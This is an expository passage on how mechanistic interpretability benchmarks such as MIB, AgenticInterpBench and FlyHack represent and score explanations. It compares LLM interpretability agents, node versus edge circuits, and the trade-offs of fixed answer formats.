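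The agent, HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), is a fixed procedure that different language models can run. For each component, the language model plans an observation, writes code to carry it out and proposes a role. It then designs an intervention to test the proposed role. If the result counts against that role, it proposes another, up to a limit of three. The language model doesn't see the five tags until it has worked through every component, so the tags can't influence its investigation.

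| Model running HYVE | Tags | Notes | Task description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On tags, Qwen looks only somewhat weaker than the others, but its notes and task descriptions are far worse. Tags are easier to guess. MAPPER is the right answer for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 44 percent. In this benchmark, only attention heads are AGGREGATORs or ROUTERs, and only MLPs have the other three roles. An agent that answered AGGREGATOR for every head and MAPPER for every MLP, without running the network, would get 104 tags right, or 64 percent, which is only slightly below Qwen's 67 percent.

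The two scores aren't on quite the same scale, since a note can earn half credit and has to satisfy both judges. But stricter grading explains only part of the gap, because even the more generous judge gave Claude's notes an average of 0.68 and Qwen's 0.27.

In one of its explanations of frac_prevs, HYVE correctly tagged head 2 as an AGGREGATOR, but its note wrongly claimed that the head attends preferentially to positions with an "x". The head gives every position so far the same weight. The judges' scale counts this note as partly correct, so the explanation scores 1 as a tag, which hides the error, and 0.5 as a note. As a program, it would probably have failed. For example, if the head gave each "x" twice the weight of any other letter, the third output on "x a x b" would be (2 + 2)/(2 + 1 + 2) = 4/5 instead of 2/3.

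Neither format records how the agent reached its answer. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, GPT-5.4's score for notes fell only from 0.46 to 0.45, and Qwen's tag accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.68. Claude and Gemini lost more, so validation did help the agents that scored best. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also worked on 31 of the tasks without HYVE's fixed procedure. It ran an intervention on only 15, and on four it never loaded the network. Its task descriptions were still as accurate as HYVE's, but its tags and notes were worse.

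This is possible because the checker compares text with an answer key and doesn't test the explanation on the network. Khan and colleagues insist that an untested hypothesis isn't a mechanistic explanation, even if it turns out to be right. They also tried to grade the agents' planned experiments, which would have provided a valuable score for the quality of the evidence. But the two human raters agreed at only 0.37 on the 68 cases, so the official scores leave this grade out.

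### The same agents on Llama

Khan and colleagues then ran HYVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. They used only notes this time, and three people rated each one.

| Model running HYVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best notes on the benchmark by a small margin and by far the worst on Llama. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, but there is a plausible reason for the reversal. For Llama, the researchers deliberately kept four components that seem important but hardly matter. For example, if we read the output of the MLP in layer 31 directly as a prediction, the correct sum is among the top five candidates on 57 percent of prompts, yet removing the MLP lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 percent.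 Gemini often mistook this kind of signal for evidence that a component causes the answer. Every component listed in the benchmark has a real role, so the benchmark could not have penalised this mistake.

The three carriers of C also show why the notes were necessary. All three move a number from one position to another, so each would have the tag ROUTER, and only a note can distinguish the main carrier from its backups. Claude first proposed that head 16.1 was a main carrier, but removing it had no effect on accuracy. Claude then proposed that 16.1 was a backup, and confirmed this by removing it together with 15.3 and 15.31.

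### Node files and edge files

MIB accepts circuits made of whole components or individual edges. It counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so the same explanation can get a different score in each format.

The compiled frac_prevs network has 23 edges, three of which implement the mechanism. A node file for the same mechanism has to include the input, the first-layer MLP and the second-layer head. These have 9, 5 and 2 outgoing edges, a total of 16, or 70 percent of the graph. MIB tests no circuit size between 50 and 100 percent, so the node file recovers nothing until the whole network is included. Its CMD, the distance from the full network's behaviour, is 0.75, the same as for a ranking that recovers nothing before the last step. The edge file's CMD is 0.15. Even if the input's edges did not count towards the circuit's size, the other two nodes would take up 30 percent of the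 graph and the node file's CMD would be 0.35.

The example exaggerates the effect because its graph is so small, but the scores for language models show the same pattern. The next table gives CMD (lower is better) before the slash and CPR (higher is better) after it. The CMD values come from Mueller and colleagues, and the CPR values from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The rows for edges are EAP and EAP-IG.

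| Method | Unit | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Object colours, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC hard, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | edges | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| Attribution patching | nodes | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.32 / 1.69 | 0.69 / 0.26 |
| With integrated gradients | edges | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
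| With integrated gradients | nodes | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.33 / 1.87 | 0.67 / 0.26 |

Edge circuits score better than node circuits on CMD for both methods, on all eleven combinations of model and task. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the number of edges each node adds, which keeps node circuits from being as sparse as edge circuits.

CPR and CMD can rank the formats differently. On the questions about object colours, node files have the highest CPR of any method for both Llama and Gemma. With Llama, the best node file reaches 1.87, compared with 1.22 for the best edge file. A researcher who looked only at CPR on this task would recommend node files, which rank last on CMD. The exact values are uncertain because the private test for this task has only 50 questions.

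These results don't isolate the effect of the file format, because the discovery methods differ too. The node version estimates what happens when a component's whole output changes, while the edge version estimates the effect on each later component separately. The model with a known circuit provides a partial check on whether circuit size explains why nodes do worse, because its score, AUROC, ignores circuit size. With integrated gradients, nodes score 0.62, fairly close to 0.71 for edges. Without them, nodes score 0.30 and edges 0.73, so circuit size can't be the only reason. A fairer comparison would convert a single ranking into both formats.

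### A circuit in cell types or connections

*FlyHack* comes closer to such a comparison. It studies flyvis, a model of the part of a fly's brain that detects motion. The network has 64 cell types and 604 classes of connection, each linking one type to another. Researchers had already trained 50 copies with the same wiring, which differ only in their learned parameters. A circuit can be a set of cell types, comparable to a node file, or a set of connection classes, comparable to an edge file.

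The behaviour to explain is that eight kinds of cell, called T4 and T5, each respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction. If $R_{\text{pref}}$ is a cell's response to its preferred direction and $R_{\text{null}}$ its response to the opposite one, its selectivity is

$$\text{DSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{null}}}{|R_{\text{pref}}| + |R_{\text{null}}|}$$

A circuit passes if at least six of the eight kinds keep half of their original selectivity and a preferred direction within 45 degrees of the original.

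The study searched ten of the copies for circuits in both formats. Adding one cell type at a time to a core of 21 produced a passing circuit in six copies, after four to nine additions. Adding one connection class at a time produced no passing circuit in any copy, even after 60 additions. Someone who had searched only by connection class might have concluded that no small circuit exists.

That conclusion would have been wrong for at least some copies. *FlyHack* converted the six successful sets of cell types into connections, which gave 71 to 164 connection classes beyond the core, then removed as many as it could and found that between 13 and 31 were enough. The search that added connections probably failed because its score was a count of cell kinds. A single connection seldom changes that count, so the search had little to guide it.

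Four to nine cell types are not necessarily a simpler explanation than 13 to 31 connections, because switching on one cell type switches on many connections. The pruned sets also aren't unique, because many of the removal steps were too close to call.

The pass mark matters as much as the unit. DSI depends only on the ratio between two responses, so responses of 0.1 and 0.02 give the same DSI as responses of 10 and 2, and a circuit can pass even if its cells hardly respond. When *FlyHack* also required the difference between the two responses to stay between half and twice its original size, only two of the six sets of cell types still passed.

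The study also tested whether a small set of connections could preserve the direction of motion that the network reports. When it set all other connections to zero, the search found no set of up to 60 connections that passed in any of the ten copies. When it instead replaced them with their average current on the same video, small sets passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. But the averages themselves carried information about the video. Only three of the small sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the network's output, so most of them could not have transmitted that information.

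### One explanation per trained network

*FlyHack* also ran the search by cell type on all 50 copies and found a passing circuit within 15 additions in 25 of them. One cell type, Mi1, was in all 25 circuits, while much of the rest varied. The pathway that anatomists consider responsible for motion detection passed in only four copies. *FlyHack* found no evidence that copies with a passing circuit were better at the basic motion task than those without one.

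A submission that names cell types is therefore a claim about one trained copy, and the same file could pass on one copy and fail on another. The copies may still work in similar ways. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, although different components carried it out. Under a format that names components, these would be separate explanations, while a program could describe them all in the same way.

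Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, since researchers tend to assume that a mechanism is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. They give an example from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers excluded every individually selective neuron and could still read task variables from the combined activity of the rest. A format that accepts only single neurons would have missed this information.

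### Behaviours that no leaderboard accepts

A format also limits which behaviours researchers can submit explanations for. To use MIB's logit difference, they have to write pairs of inputs with short, definite answers. This works for names, sums and multiple-choice questions, but it is much harder for a behaviour such as writing a cautious summary, which has no single correct next word.

The two tracks change the sentence about Mary and John in different ways, so a good score in each is evidence about a different distinction. The circuit track replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that no name appears twice. The variable track swaps the two names in different places to separate the identity of the repeated name from its position.

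The model also has to be good at the task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, MIB focuses on model-task combinations where accuracy is at least 75 percent. Llama-3.1 8B is still on the leaderboard for the name task, although Mueller and colleagues measured its accuracy there at 71 percent. The circuit track covers 11 of the 20 possible combinations of its four models and five tasks, if addition and subtraction count as one task. Llama is scored on all five tasks, and GPT-2 small only on the name task. Gemma and Qwen aren't scored on arithmetic because they split numbers into single digits, which doesn't suit the benchmark's setup for that task.

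Requiring accuracy makes sense because a network that can't add may have no mechanism for addition to find. But the rule also keeps explanations of failure off the leaderboard, even an exact account of why Qwen gets most additions wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the variable track to cases where models fail.

Benchmarks derived from programs select for different explanations. Every circuit in AgenticInterpBench began as a RASP program, so its tasks are limited to those that someone could write as a few exact steps, such as counting, sorting and matching. The average circuit has fewer than two explained components. The benchmark therefore leaves out the tangled networks for which D-RASP extraction failed. It probably also contains few backup components, because training penalises any contribution from components outside the intended circuit. Khan and colleagues acknowledge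 that their circuits are smaller and more algorithmic than many mechanisms in language models.

A high score on these tasks is evidence that an agent can recognise a short program inside a network. The tasks don't test whether the agent can tell when a network has no short program, because the answer key always contains one.

### Why accept a narrow format?

The best argument for a narrow format is that it makes results comparable. Mueller and colleagues built MIB because researchers often tested new methods with their own metrics, which made it hard to tell whether the methods were improvements. If every team chose its own task, counterfactual inputs and measure of success, a better score might reflect an easier test.

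MIB found that sparse autoencoders' features were generally no better than a network's own dimensions. It could compare them because both go into the same form and the checker makes the same swaps for both. If one group had submitted written labels and the other a list of dimensions, nobody could have made this comparison.

Narrow answers are also easy to grade and leave less room for argument. A program can mark 163 tags instantly and always give the same result, while prose notes need two language models and a human check. AgenticInterpBench uses both tags and notes, so the notes can show when an agent, such as Qwen, does passably on the tags without understanding the components.

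A shared format makes explanations comparable, but it also influences what researchers study, because teams that want to rank well will work on explanations the format can express. Mueller and colleagues accept this openly when they call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". MIB rewards finding edges and isolating variables in tasks that models already do well, and gives no credit for identifying backup heads or the causes of errors.

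A benchmark can reduce this drawback while keeping its fixed tasks by translating submissions into a second format and scoring them again. *FlyHack*, for example, converted explanations based on cell types into ones based on connections. This required no new explanations from submitters and found small sets of connections that a direct search had missed. The translation works only from coarse to fine, though. A checker can automatically expand a node into its edges, but it can't turn a list of edges into a statement of what they compute.
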